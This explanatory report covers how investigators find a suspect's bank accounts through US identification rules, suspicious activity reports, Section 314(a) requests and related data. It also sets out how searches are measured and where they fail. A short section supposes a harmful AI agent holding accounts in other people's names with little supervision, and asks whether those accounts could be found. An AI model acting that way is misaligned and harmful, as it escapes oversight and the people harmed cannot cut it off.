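# How governments find every account tied to a wrongdoer, and whether they could do it for an AI agent

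## Why finding every account is hard

Financial intelligence is information that governments gather from banks and other financial firms to detect crime and find the people behind it. Governments commonly use it to work out where a suspect keeps money. Investigators who suspect someone of fraud want to know which banks that person uses so that they can read the records, identify accomplices and stop the money from leaving. Finding every account is hard because a person can open accounts at as many banks, brokers and payment companies as will accept the application, and each firm keeps its own records. Some of the most important accounts may not be in the suspect's name.

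### What a bank records about a customer

The eCFR, the online edition of U.S. federal regulations, sets out what a bank must obtain before it opens an account. *Customer identification program requirements for banks* lists four details: a name, a date of birth if the customer is an individual, an address, and an identification number. Americans must give a taxpayer number, but foreigners can give a passport number instead. Anyone who later searches for the customer has to match on details like these, which are called identifiers.

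The bank must also verify the customer's identity, though it may finish doing so after the account is open. It can use a driver's licence or passport for an individual, and articles of incorporation for a company. It can also verify identity without documents, for instance by comparing the customer's answers with a credit bureau's file. It must reach a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It keeps the identifying details until five years after the account closes.

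People do get past these checks. The FDIC (2025), a US bank regulator, and two other agencies noted in an order on collecting taxpayer numbers that people who commit fraud have often opened their accounts online with false or stolen identification. The same order lets banks get the taxpayer number from a third party instead of the customer. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects reports of financial crime, had found no sign that fraud depended on where the number came from. A stolen identity hinders a search for accounts more than a missing one does, because the bank's file looks complete and matches a real person, the victim of the theft.

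Under the rule, all of this stays in the bank's own files. A bank may check references with other institutions, but it has no duty to find out where else a customer banks. Singapore's government built COSMIC, a data-sharing platform for banks, because of this gap. The law firm Rahmat Lim's *Bill introduced to establish platform for financial institutions to share information* explains that criminals spread transactions over a network of accounts at different firms and move from one firm to the next. HSBC (2022), writing about Singapore before the platform existed, said that when it closed a criminal's account, usually nothing stopped that person from opening another elsewhere, and confidentiality law could forbid the first bank to warn the second.

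### Accounts a target holds and accounts a target controls

Even if every bank in a country searched its records perfectly and answered the same day, a search for the target's name would find only the accounts that the target *holds*, meaning those where the bank's records show the target as the customer. The target may also *control* accounts, meaning that someone else is the customer but the target decides what happens to the money. That customer may be a company. If it is a friend, a relative or a paid stranger, the account is called a nominee account.

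When a customer is a company, US banks have also had to identify its beneficial owners, the people behind it, since May 2018. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) restates the definition as everyone who owns 25 percent or more of the company, directly or indirectly, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it. If five partners own 20 percent each, none meets the ownership threshold, and the bank need record only one manager.

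The bank gets the names of a company's owners from the company, through a person who certifies that they are accurate. The bank then verifies that the people on the form are who they claim to be, which does little to reveal an owner the company left off. The federal database of company owners is of little use for checking the names, because in March 2025 FinCEN exempted US companies from reporting to it (Congressional Research Service, *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)*, 2026).

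Until February 2026, a bank had to identify a company's owners again every time the company opened another account. FinCEN now requires this only when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier answers, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. Banks had complained for years that the repetition was expensive and useless, and WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) also says it had little value. That is probably true for ordinary companies, but not for one that quietly changes hands after opening its first account, because the bank can keep opening accounts based on the old owners' names until something prompts it to check again. On 17 November 2026, FinCEN proposed writing the change into the permanent rule, with comments due by 19 January 2027.

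Nominees who are individuals are even harder to detect. The beneficial-owner rule covers companies and similar entities, so if a man opens an account for his cousin to use, the bank treats the man as the customer. HSBC describes recruited "mules", people who let criminals use their accounts, who present genuine identity papers and conceal only what the account is for. The bank correctly records the mule's identity but not who is really using the account, and it may notice nothing until the payments stop fitting the customer's profile. An executive order of May 2026 calls for banks to identify both "nominal and beneficial owners" of accounts, according to Mondaq's *White House Executive Orders on Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System*. But the November proposal, which carries out part of that order, would change how often banks ask companies about owners, what they may ask about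 immigration status and which tax numbers they can accept. None of these changes would require a bank to check whether an individual customer holds an account for someone else.

### What a financial intelligence unit can and cannot do

Most searches centre on the financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national body that receives reports of suspicious transactions, analyses them and passes the results to investigators. The Financial Action Task Force, which writes the international standards on money laundering, defines the FIU's job in *Recommendation 29*, also published by its Caribbean counterpart, CFATF. An FIU should be able to ask a bank for more information and should have timely access to financial, administrative and police records. Its analysts use these to identify targets, trace transactions and work out who is connected to whom. The FIU also decides what to pass on, even when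 the police have asked for information.

FinCEN, the American FIU, received almost 28 million reports of all kinds in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Police agencies use these reports to support investigations. FinCEN can fine a bank, but it has no power to run a criminal investigation or arrest anyone.

An FIU can often learn that an account exists without being able to do much about it. In a 314(a) request, FinCEN has US financial institutions search their records for a named subject. FinCEN's fact sheet on these requests calls a match "lead information only" (FinCEN, 2025). Investigators learn which bank to approach, but to get the statements, the application form or the list of people who paid into the account, they need a subpoena (a legal order to hand over documents) or some other legal process, and they have to meet the legal standard for it.

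Freezing the money takes another power, which many FIUs lack. The Egmont Group, the international association through which FIUs exchange information, received survey answers from 139 of them for its *Annual Report 2024–2025*. Of these, 97 can suspend a transaction, 58 can freeze funds and 18 can seize them. The 81 that can't freeze funds have to persuade someone else to freeze a suspect's account, and the suspect can empty it in the meantime.

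### How to look

A government looking for a target's accounts can start with the reports banks have already filed. A bank that suspects a crime must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) without being asked, and investigators can search these reports at any time. But the reports only cover accounts that someone already found suspicious.

The government can also ask every bank at once, as FinCEN does with a 314(a) request. This can find accounts that have raised no suspicion, but only if they match the identifiers in the request. Banks can also ask each other. US law protects registered institutions from liability when they exchange information about suspects, which is known as 314(b) sharing. This draws on what bank staff have noticed about a customer's behaviour as well as on names, but it is voluntary, so it reaches only the banks that take part. Some countries, many of them in Europe,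 have a central register that shows which banks hold accounts for a person. The government can search the register instead of asking the banks, but it finds only the accounts the register covers.

To find accounts abroad, an FIU will often have to ask a foreign FIU, which then uses its own country's version of these methods.

Following the money starts from an account instead of a name. Investigators take one known account, see where its payments went, find out who holds the receiving accounts, and repeat. This can expose a nominee account that no name search would find. It cannot reach an account that has never exchanged money with the others, and a cash withdrawal can end the trail. It also requires transaction records at each step, so investigators may again need legal process for each bank.

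### Measuring a search

Suppose a man runs a fraud through ten accounts. Six are in his own name, three belong to companies he runs through hired directors, and one is his cousin's. Investigators ask every bank to search for his name. The banks report his own six accounts and two that belong to a stranger with the same name.

*Completeness*, which statisticians call recall, is the share of the target's accounts that the search found. Here it is 6/10, or 60 percent. The share of matches that are right, called precision, is 6/8, or 75 percent.

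The first fraction depends heavily on which accounts the denominator includes. If it includes only accounts in the man's own name, the search found six out of six, but he is still moving money through four others. The denominator should be ten if the goal is to stop him.

Improving one measure also tends to worsen the other. Suppose the investigators add the hired directors' names to the search and allow for loose spellings, and the banks now find eight of the ten accounts, along with 20 that belong to strangers. Completeness rises to 80 percent, but only 8 of the 28 matches, about 29 percent, are right. Someone has to check each wrong match, and each one puts a stranger's finances under suspicion for no reason.

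*Delay* is the time from the decision to search until investigators have a usable answer. The banks' searches are only part of it. If the investigators decide on 1 March, get the request approved and sent on 6 March, hear from the last bank on 20 March and finish weeding out the stranger's accounts on 25 March, the delay is 24 days, and the banks took 14 of them. Delay can also make the answer less complete, because the man may open more accounts after the banks run their searches. If he opens three, the investigators have found 6 of his 13 accounts, or 46 percent, by the time they can act.

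The reader knows that the invented case has ten accounts, but real investigators would see only the eight matches and could not tell whether they were missing four accounts or forty. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025* gives the number of positive responses institutions sent to 314(a) requests, but not the number of accounts they missed. Nobody has the full list, unless perhaps the target confesses or the police seize the target's books.

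Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of the total number of accounts. If one search finds six accounts, another finds five, and three appear in both, then the first search found three-fifths of the second's accounts. If it found the same share of all the accounts, there are ten. But this works only if the two searches miss accounts independently, and they usually won't. An account in a stranger's name is hard for both to find, so the estimate will tend to be too low.

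The other way to get a full list of criminal accounts is to simulate the data. *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, needed payment data with every criminal account labelled, but found no real data like that. Its team simulated a country with eight banks, 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and 2,000 money-laundering schemes. Each detection model then flagged the 1 percent of accounts that looked riskiest. Banks that could see only their own customers caught 44 percent of the criminal accounts. A payment system operator, which sees payments between all the banks but knows much less about the customers, caught 39 percent. Working together, they caught 49 percent.

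These numbers don't apply to a search for one target's accounts. Hertha's models looked for suspicious behaviour by anyone, without starting from a name, and the simulation left out business accounts, which would include many of the accounts a target controls. The BIS Innovation Hub could calculate completeness only because its own team had put the criminals in the simulation. The Hub notes that the real financial system never identifies the vast majority of financial crime.

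### Where AI agents come in

Suppose a government wants to find every account used by a harmful AI agent, so that it can cut off the agent's money. By a harmful AI agent, I mean an AI system that acts through tools and accounts with little supervision and is causing serious harm. This one uses accounts at many institutions. The identification rules provide for individuals, who have dates of birth, and for companies and other entities, which have founding papers. Software has neither, so the bank's file would name someone or something else as the customer, perhaps a person who doesn't know the account exists. The questions are which identifiers investigators could search for, what share of the accounts each channel would find, and whether the answers would arrive before the agent had replaced the old accounts with new ones.

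## Suspicious activity reports: searching what banks have already reported

The quickest place to look for a suspect's accounts is in the suspicious activity reports that banks have already filed. US financial firms filed 4.8 million of them in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN. The reports go into one database, which police and other agencies can search by name. A search can find an account only if a bank has included it in a report.

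### From an alert to a report

Suppose the fraudster with ten accounts, from the example above, runs one of his companies' accounts at a regional bank, where a hired director signed the application. On 1 March four strangers pay a total of $9,000 into it, and by evening the money has gone to an account abroad.

Large banks usually run software over all their accounts, while small ones may have staff read daily or monthly lists of unusual transactions. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners follow, describes both methods. The software applies fixed rules, or compares a customer's payments with that customer's past payments and with those of similar customers. In one of the manual's examples, a fixed rule flags only customers who move more than $10,000 in cash in a day, so it misses people who keep their deposits slightly below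 that amount. Employees also report unusual activity they notice, and a bank should review a customer's account when it receives a subpoena about that customer. The regulators accept that no bank can catch all suspicious activity.

An alert only means someone should take a look. An analyst checks the customer's file for an innocent explanation, such as an inheritance or a house sale, and recommends whether to report. A manager or committee then decides. FFIEC calls this decision "inherently subjective" and tells examiners not to fault a bank for failing to file unless the failure is significant or in bad faith. If the bank decides against a report, FinCEN receives nothing. FinCEN (2025) and the bank regulators confirmed in an FAQ that the bank doesn't have to write down its reasons. An investigator who searches the database therefore can't tell an account that a bank examined and cleared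 from one that no bank ever looked at.

Under the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file a report when activity adds up to at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade reporting rules, or that the transaction makes no sense for this customer and has no reasonable explanation the bank can find. Bank regulators set separate thresholds for other crimes: $5,000 if the bank can identify a suspect, $25,000 if it can't, and any amount if an insider at the bank is involved. For money services businesses, such as firms that transmit money, the threshold is $2,000, according to the Treasury inspector general's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026).

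The company's $9,000 counts as one sum, so it passes the threshold. If the strangers had paid in $4,000, the bank would not have had to report it, but could have done so with the same protection from lawsuits.

### How long a report takes

The bank has 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that may justify a report. If it has no suspect by then, it can take another 30 days to look for one, but it must file within 60 days in any case.

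In practice banks have longer than that. FFIEC explains that the time limit starts when the bank has reviewed the activity and concluded that it meets the legal definition of suspicious, rather than at the alert. The bank should finish this review in a "reasonable period of time", but the regulators have not said how many days that is.

Suppose the company makes the payments on 1 March, a monthly list flags them on 31 March, and an analyst finishes the review on 30 April. If the bank names the hired director as the suspect, it can file as late as 30 May, 90 days after the payments. If it has no suspect, it can file as late as 29 June, 120 days after. Both figures assume that the analyst finishes 60 days after the payments, which could take far less time at a bank with good software and a short queue, or more time elsewhere.

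Later reports on the same account can be slower still. If suspicious activity continues, FinCEN suggests that a bank wait 90 days after its first report and then file the next one within 30 days. On that schedule, money that moves the day after the first report may not appear in the database for another 119 days. Banks can file sooner, and they don't have to follow the schedule. They also don't have to separately review the customer after filing, as long as their ordinary monitoring is good enough to catch further suspicious activity.

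In urgent cases, such as a laundering scheme still under way, the bank must phone law enforcement immediately as well as file a report. It generally calls the local office of the FBI or the tax service's criminal investigators. That office can act the same day, but everyone else who searches the database has to wait for the report.

Banks complain about the work each report takes. The Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024) puts it at 21.41 hours, against FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. The institute lobbies for large banks, so it has an interest in a high number. It surveyed 15 of its members, each with at least $100 billion in assets, and counted the time they spent producing and reviewing a report as well as filing it. It left out reports that concern only fraud, which other departments usually handle. The survey therefore doesn't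 measure how long a report takes at a small bank, or how long a routine fraud report takes at any bank. Still, FinCEN's figure seems too low for the review process in the examiners' manual, unless it leaves out most of that process.

Even 21 hours is less than three working days for one person. If a report takes three or four months to reach FinCEN, most of that time is probably spent waiting for the monthly list, for an analyst to reach the alert, and for a committee to meet. An investigator's search may take minutes, but it shows the accounts that banks had noticed some months ago, so an account the fraudster opened last month probably won't be there.

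### What a search finds

The bank files its report electronically. It fills in what it knows about the suspect, ticks "unknown" for required details it doesn't have, and writes a narrative explaining what looked wrong. Investigators can then find the report with BSA Search, FinCEN's web tool, named after the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind these reports. They can load lists of names, identification numbers and addresses into the tool.

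FinCEN reports that 464 federal, state and local agencies had access to BSA Search in fiscal 2025, and that their staff ran 2.52 million searches. Certain federal agencies that search the data through their own systems instead ran another 61.38 million, 96 percent of the total.

When an investigator finds a report, the bank must hand over the report's supporting documents on request, without a subpoena. This makes a suspicious activity report more useful than a match from a 314(a) request, which shows investigators only where to look. The supporting documents are the records that helped the bank decide to file, and the bank must keep them for five years. They might include the company's account application and its March payments. Investigators still need legal process to get the rest of the account's history.

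Suppose banks have reported five of the fraudster's ten accounts: three in his own name, the company account and his cousin's. A search for his name finds three, so completeness is 30 percent. The report on the company account may name only the hired director, but if it gives an address that the fraudster also used at another bank, a search for that address can find the report. The cousin's account may also be found if a bank employee noticed the fraudster giving the cousin instructions and the bank named both men in its report. Bank staff sometimes see who is really running an account, and a report is one of the few places where they can record it for investigators to find.

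The other five accounts are missing because nobody has reported them. The database also holds some accounts that no one found suspicious. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and they filed 21.5 million of these reports in fiscal 2025. Americans must also report their own foreign accounts if these hold more than $10,000 in total. Neither type of report helps much in finding a US bank account that sends and receives only electronic payments.

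Some kinds of firm file few suspicious activity reports. Of the 4.8 million reports in fiscal 2025, banks and other deposit-takers filed 2.8 million and money services businesses 1.26 million. Securities and futures firms filed 102,000, and insurers 6,000. Registered investment advisers don't have to file until January 2028 because FinCEN postponed the rule, according to a note in the rule's text on GovInfo.

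The ten largest filers sent about 45 percent of all suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN. The figures don't show whether this is only because those firms have more customers or also because they watch their customers more closely. If they do watch more closely, a suspect who banks only with small firms is harder to find by searching these reports.

Nobody publishes the share of a suspect's accounts that these reports cover. The closest published figure is the share of investigations with a report of any kind, including cash reports. At the tax service's criminal investigation division, 88.6 percent of the cases opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one report associated with the main subject. The FBI's figures are much lower. Among its active investigations, 38.8 percent of those into complex financial crime and 15.1 percent of those into international terrorism were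 linked to a suspicious activity or cash report. The tax service investigates people who hide income and launder money, so it makes sense that banks would have reported more of them.

All of these figures overstate how complete a search for the accounts of someone like the fraudster would be. An investigation counts as covered if there is a single report, even if the suspect has nine other accounts that no bank has reported.

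### How much the reports help

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) contains the best evidence on who uses the reports. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, including the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. It estimated that more than 72 percent had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018 (margin of error at most three percentage points). Investigators most often found the reports useful for identifying new subjects and expanding existing cases, which is roughly what a search for unknown accounts requires.

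This is strong evidence that federal investigators look at the reports, but weaker evidence that the reports affect the outcomes of investigations, because someone who used them only once in four years counts as a user. Local police use them much less. GAO estimated that relatively few local agencies without direct access asked for a search in 2018, and some may not have known the reports existed. A local detective could be investigating the fraudster without knowing that the database contains a report on the company account.

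GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), which drew on documents and interviews with officials, found that most agencies don't record how they use the reports or whether the reports affect a case. Congress had told the Justice Department to give the Treasury yearly figures, including how often the reports contributed to arrests and convictions. None of the agencies the department contacted supplied those figures. Their data systems made it hard to connect a search for a report with the outcome of a case. Two agencies did track some uses, but the department left their data out because it had no procedure for following up its requests.

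The department has since surveyed its agencies about what they could record, and its second yearly report contained more statistics. GAO has closed both of its recommendations as implemented. Even with better records, it would be hard to tell whether the police would have found a suspect anyway. FinCEN reports that the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" Bank Secrecy Act reports in fiscal 2025. The report may have started some of these cases, while in others an agent may have come across it long after the FBI knew whom to arrest. The second kind seems to be common at the tax service, where only 11.7 percent of the investigations opened that year began with a report.

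FinCEN also surveys its users, and 91 percent of the respondents who search the data said it helped to detect and deter crime. But only about 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN had counted more than 12,000 users a year earlier. People who find the data useful are probably more likely to answer a survey about it.

The Bank Policy Institute's findings are much less encouraging. In its study of 640,000 reports that banks filed in 2017, about 4 percent led to any follow-up from law enforcement. But a bank can easily miss how its reports are used. If an investigator reads a report, notes the account number and never calls the bank, the bank will probably count the report as ignored. The 4 percent is better read as the share of reports that led someone to contact the bank.

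FinCEN's analysts also look for patterns across many reports, which takes much longer than a search. In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of digital-asset investment scams, in which criminals befriend people online and talk them into fake cryptocurrency investments. It covered 33,904 reports, with about $12.7 billion in suspected scam activity. Banks and other firms had filed the oldest of these reports almost three years earlier and the newest eight months earlier. The delay didn't affect investigators who had a name to search, because they could have found each report soon after it arrived. But scam centres hire professional launderers to open accounts and set up shell companies, so many of the accounts in the reports had probably gone out of use by the time the analysis appeared.

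### Secrecy and access

The system depends on the suspect not knowing about the report. A bank must not reveal a report, or anything that would show one exists, to the customer or anyone else except a short list of authorities and, in some cases, its own corporate group. If someone subpoenas the report in a private lawsuit, the bank must refuse and tell FinCEN.

The secrecy rules still let banks discuss the facts behind a report. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which four other regulators also signed, explains what banks may say. A bank can ask a customer where money came from, or explain that it is closing an account because of suspected fraud. It can also discuss dates, amounts and parties with another bank, which matters for the voluntary sharing covered later. The statement did not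 change the law. The regulators were responding to comments on a 2025 consultation about payment fraud, which asked how banks could keep customers informed without breaking the secrecy rules.

Honest customers will benefit because they can clear up a mistake, but so will the fraudster. If the bank tells the hired director in May that it is closing the company's account over suspected fraud, the fraudster has time to move his money elsewhere before an investigator has read the report. FinCEN and the regulators acknowledge that a customer may work out from such facts that a report exists, but they still permit the conversation. Police who know about an account before the bank closes it can ask the bank, preferably in writing, to leave it open so they can keep watching it, but the bank makes the final decision.

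Government access is much broader than the secrecy rules might suggest. In February 2026 the Treasury's inspector general published an audit of how FinCEN shares its data with other agencies. As of 2019, FinCEN had given about 14,000 outside users direct access. It had also given complete copies of the data to 11 agencies, which opened them to about 35,000 more people. The inspector general found no record of why FinCEN began giving out copies, and no evidence that it had checked whether the agencies still needed them. One of the 11, a bank regulator, had its copy for more than ten years without a written agreement. FinCEN's own lists showed different numbers of agencies with copies.

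The auditors made 14 recommendations, and FinCEN accepted them all. It said it had already renewed more than 70 percent of its agreements with other agencies. The audit covered permissions and paperwork, so it doesn't show whether anyone misused the data. A separate report will cover how FinCEN monitors what users do with it. Still, most people in the database have not been convicted of anything, and someone snooping on them could have gone unnoticed among tens of thousands of other users. Restricting the copies would protect privacy, but agencies use them for most of their searches, so it would probably make some accounts harder to find.

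### Fewer reports or more

US regulators are trying to make banks concentrate on the most important cases. In April, FinCEN proposed a rule, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), that would overhaul the programmes through which banks monitor customers. Banks would put more resources into higher-risk customers and activities, and regulators would pursue "significant or systemic" failures instead of technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the April proposal, published a matching one in July. Both were still proposals in late October. FinCEN plans to give firms 12 months to comply after the final rule, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), so the changes are unlikely to take effect before late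 2027.

The argument for this is that banks waste effort on reports nobody needs. Regulators may punish a bank for a missing report but rarely for a useless one, so a bank that is afraid of its examiner will report a doubtful customer to be safe. Bank Policy Institute president Greg Baer complains that examiners push banks to investigate irrelevant matters. The Treasury largely agrees, and FinCEN (2025) included a promise to "de-prioritize low-value activity" when it announced its answers to banks' questions. One answer was that a cash deposit close to $10,000 does not by itself require a report. If analysts spent less time on such deposits, they could investigate the serious cases sooner and write better narratives about them.

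When GAO asked about doubling the $5,000 threshold, FinCEN calculated that banks would have filed 21 percent fewer suspicious activity reports in 2018. At the 2025 volume for banks and other deposit-takers, the same percentage drop would mean about 590,000 fewer reports a year. Law enforcement agencies told GAO that a higher threshold would give them less intelligence and hurt their investigations. A search of the database can't find an account that no bank has reported.

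Who is right depends on what the reports are for. An analyst who reads them to discover new schemes has limited time, and hundreds of thousands of dull reports get in the way. They don't get in the way of someone searching for a known name, because a computer can skip the irrelevant ones. A two-line report about a $6,000 transfer is valuable to that person if it gives an account number that nobody else has connected to the suspect. But banks pay to write such reports, and the great majority will be useless.

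Raising the threshold would also help criminals who spread money over many accounts more than those who use one. A fraudster who splits $200,000 across 25 accounts, $8,000 in each, could avoid mandatory reporting altogether, while one who moves it all through a single account would gain nothing. The April proposal has a similar weakness even if the threshold stays the same, because it would let banks watch low-risk customers less, and the cousin's account, with genuine identity papers and modest payments, looks exactly like a low-risk customer's.

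## Section 314(a): asking every US bank about a name

A search of suspicious activity reports would miss five of the fraudster's ten accounts, because no bank has reported those five. To look for them, investigators can make a request under Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. FinCEN sends each 314(a) request to more than 12,000 financial institutions. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), agencies made 1,065 requests that year about 6,883 subjects.

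### From suspicion to subpoena

Before a federal agency investigating the fraudster can ask banks about him, the eCFR's *Special Information Sharing Procedures To Deter Money Laundering and Terrorist Activity* requires it to certify in writing that it reasonably suspects him, on credible evidence, of money laundering or terrorist activity. Fraud alone doesn't qualify, but money laundering covers many transactions with the proceeds of other crimes, so a man who moves stolen money through ten accounts probably does. The subject can be an individual, a company or another organisation. The agency must also give banks enough identifiers, such as a date of birth, an address and a social security number, to tell him apart from people with similar names.

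In a money-laundering case, the agency must also certify that the matter is significant and that it couldn't find the information by ordinary methods. FinCEN's *Expansion of Special Information Sharing Procedures To Deter Money Laundering* (2010) opened the programme to state, local and some foreign police. It lists factors that make a case significant, such as the amount of money, the seriousness of the crime and whether it crosses borders, but sets no minimum sum. State, local and foreign agencies must list the methods they have already tried. Foreign agencies can apply only if their country gives US police similar access, and in practice they come from the European Union.

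FinCEN then reviews the request. In fiscal years 2010 to 2012, agencies submitted 745 requests, and FinCEN accepted 711 and rejected 34, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *FinCEN's 314 Information Sharing Programs Are Useful But Need FinCEN's Attention* (2017). It rejected those 34 after the agencies failed to answer its questions, so it seems that any agency that did answer got its search. Agencies may have sent in only strong cases, but the review also may not have been very demanding.

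Every two weeks, FinCEN posts the approved requests on a secure website and notifies its contacts at the institutions. A bank downloads the list and checks it against its records. It must look for any account the fraudster has now or had in the past 12 months. It also checks the past six months for money transfers he sent or received, and for transactions outside an account, such as buying a money order. Employees then review the apparent matches.

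If the bank has a match, an employee ticks a box next to his name and clicks "submit". FinCEN instructs banks without a match not to reply. The bank must keep the request secret. It doesn't have to freeze or close his account, but it may consider the request when deciding whether to keep him as a customer.

A bank's report of a match is only a lead. If five banks report a match for a suspect, the investigator needs a subpoena or other legal process for each bank to get the account records.

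### How long the answer takes

A request that FinCEN approves just after a posting can wait up to 14 days for the next one. Banks then have 14 days to reply, so the last answer can arrive 28 days after approval. If approvals are spread evenly across the cycle, the reply deadline falls an average of 21 days after approval. FinCEN's review and the requesting agency's paperwork take additional time.

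The example at the start assumed no wait for a posting, which gave a delay of 24 days from the decision on 1 March. If FinCEN had posted its last list on 5 March, the day before the request was ready, the request would go out on 19 March and banks could reply until 2 April. Ruling out strangers' accounts would take the same five days, so the investigators would have their answer on 7 April, 37 days after the decision.

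They would get the first matches sooner than that. FinCEN used to hold all the replies until the two weeks were up, but since May 2016 it has emailed positive replies to the requesting agency every night. An agent can therefore prepare a subpoena for one bank while others are still searching. Agents told the inspector general's auditors that banks almost always replied on time.

It is unclear whether FinCEN ever moves faster in an emergency. The regulation would allow it, because it sets no posting schedule and requires banks to reply by the deadline in FinCEN's request. FinCEN says the two-week cycle is what "generally" happens. The *Treasury FinCEN Lapse Plan* lists 314(a) requests among the time-sensitive work that continues during a government shutdown. But FinCEN's fact sheet mentions no emergency procedure or shorter deadline.

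FinCEN has used a shorter deadline before. When the programme began in November 2002, it sent names by email and fax and wanted answers within seven business days, according to BankersOnline's *Status of the USA PATRIOT Act Section 314(a)/Information Requests*. An investigator who already suspects that a particular bank holds an account can also skip FinCEN and subpoena that bank directly.

### What a match is worth

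The 711 requests in the audit named more than 8,500 subjects and produced more than 50,000 matches. Comparing them with fiscal 2025 shows how the programme has changed:

| | Fiscal 2010–2012 (three years) | Fiscal 2025 (one year) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 711 | 1,065 |
| Subjects | over 8,500 | 6,883 |
| Matches | over 50,000 | 64,259 |
| Subjects per request | about 12 | about 6.5 |
| Matches per request | about 70 | about 60 |
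| Matches per subject | about 6 | about 9 |

A match means only that an institution has ticked a subject's name, so nine matches per subject does not mean nine accounts. The reason for a match might be a single money order, an account that the subject closed ten months ago, or a stranger with the same name. Agents told the auditors that the replies were accurate on the whole but included some false matches. One agency found even these useful, because the same name with a different social security number can mean that someone is changing identity. The auditors also found six duplicate replies among the 76 requests they examined, a problem that FinCEN says it has since fixed. The number of matches can also be too low, because a bank ticks the name only once even if the subject has four accounts there.

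According to FinCEN's 2021 fact sheet, agencies that sent feedback reported an average of 10 new accounts and 47 new transactions per request. That is only about two new accounts per subject if a request has 6 subjects, or about one if it has 12.

The regulation requires banks to report details of each match, including account numbers, the date and type of each transaction, and the identifiers the customer gave. FinCEN waived this requirement in 2003 to reduce the burden on banks and get answers to investigators sooner. Agents told the auditors that the missing details slowed them down. For example, an agent may subpoena account records, learn that the match was only a transaction, and have to prepare a second subpoena. Two bank regulators said that providing the details would not burden the banks they supervised.

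FinCEN agreed to tell banks that they may add details in a comment box, but in 2025 it still required them only to tick a box to report a match. A second box, showing whether the match is an account or only a transaction, would probably take banks little effort and save some investigators a wasted subpoena.

Investigators seem to value the programme. FinCEN reported in a 2021 fact sheet that 95 percent of requests had contributed to arrests or indictments, but that number is hard to trust because it comes from agencies that chose to give feedback. FinCEN had feedback on only 165 of the 503 earlier requests that the auditors examined. The survey also asked whether new accounts or transactions had helped to obtain a complaint, indictment or arrest and, if so, "how many?", without making clear what the agency should count. The agencies that the auditors interviewed were very positive, but these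 were the six that had made 79 percent of the requests, so the interviews left out any agency that had tried the programme once and found it useless.

### Which accounts the search misses

About 2,400 institutions reported a match during the three years the auditors examined. More than 22,000 had taken part in the programme by then, so roughly nine in ten reported nothing. Most of these were probably small firms that had never dealt with any of the subjects. But FinCEN counts a non-reply as "no match", so it can't distinguish a bank that searched properly and found nothing from one whose software missed a misspelled name. The portal records which lists a bank has downloaded, not how well the bank searched for the names on them, and banks don't have to keep records of their searches.

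FinCEN doesn't seem to know how often banks miss a true match. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal* (2025), a notice about the work these requests create, FinCEN asked the public whether automated searches ever miss one. It could measure how often this happens by adding a few subjects whose accounts it already knew about and counting how many the banks found.

The notice also shows that FinCEN doesn't ask every business it could. The law covers an estimated 575,873 businesses, including casinos, pawnbrokers, travel agencies and car dealers. In 2024 FinCEN sent requests to 12,839 of them, or 2.2 percent. About a third of those, or roughly 4,300, were banks or credit unions. According to the notice, the country has 9,384 banks and credit unions, so on FinCEN's own figures fewer than half receive the requests. FinCEN doesn't explain the difference, but it may have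 classified some banks under another heading.

Coverage of money transmitters is also thin. They are a type of money services business, and FinCEN listed some money services businesses among the recipients in 2022. About half of the recipients in 2024, or 6,400, were neither banks nor securities firms. Even if all of them were money services businesses, they would be less than a quarter of the 28,456 registered ones, not counting their 229,161 agents. Payment apps and cryptocurrency exchanges that transmit money for customers are generally money services businesses too, so FinCEN can ask them, but its figures don't show whether it does. A few large apps have very many customers, so whether FinCEN asks those apps matters more than how many small transmitters it leaves out.

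Even a bank that gets the request may not be able to identify the subject. In 2019 a credit union association complained that some subjects were listed without multiple identifiers, such as a date of birth, according to FinCEN (2019). In 2025, six of the eight organisations that commented on the programme asked for as many identifiers as possible. One suggested requiring agencies to give the same details that banks must collect when a customer opens an account.

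If a request gives only a common name and an old address, a bank must either report several strangers or risk leaving out the suspect. Stricter rules about the identifying details a request must include would reduce both errors, but they would also rule out searches for people whom investigators know only by name and address. These people's accounts are often the hardest to find any other way.

More identifiers would not help find accounts that the fraudster controls through companies. Banks collect the names of companies' owners, but FinCEN does not expect this information to add to their duties under 314(a), according to guidance quoted in BankersOnline's *314(a) and Beneficial Ownership rules*. A bank could therefore have a form that names the fraudster as a company's owner and still not have to report the company's account. The investigator can get around this by naming the company as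 a subject too, but only if they know about the company and have credible evidence against it.

The search is also a one-time check of each list, and banks don't have to watch for later activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Terrorist/Anti-Money Laundering Information-Sharing by Financial Institutions under FINCEN's Regulations* (2014). If the fraudster opens an account the day after his bank runs the search, nobody will report it unless FinCEN specifically asked for future accounts or makes a new request.

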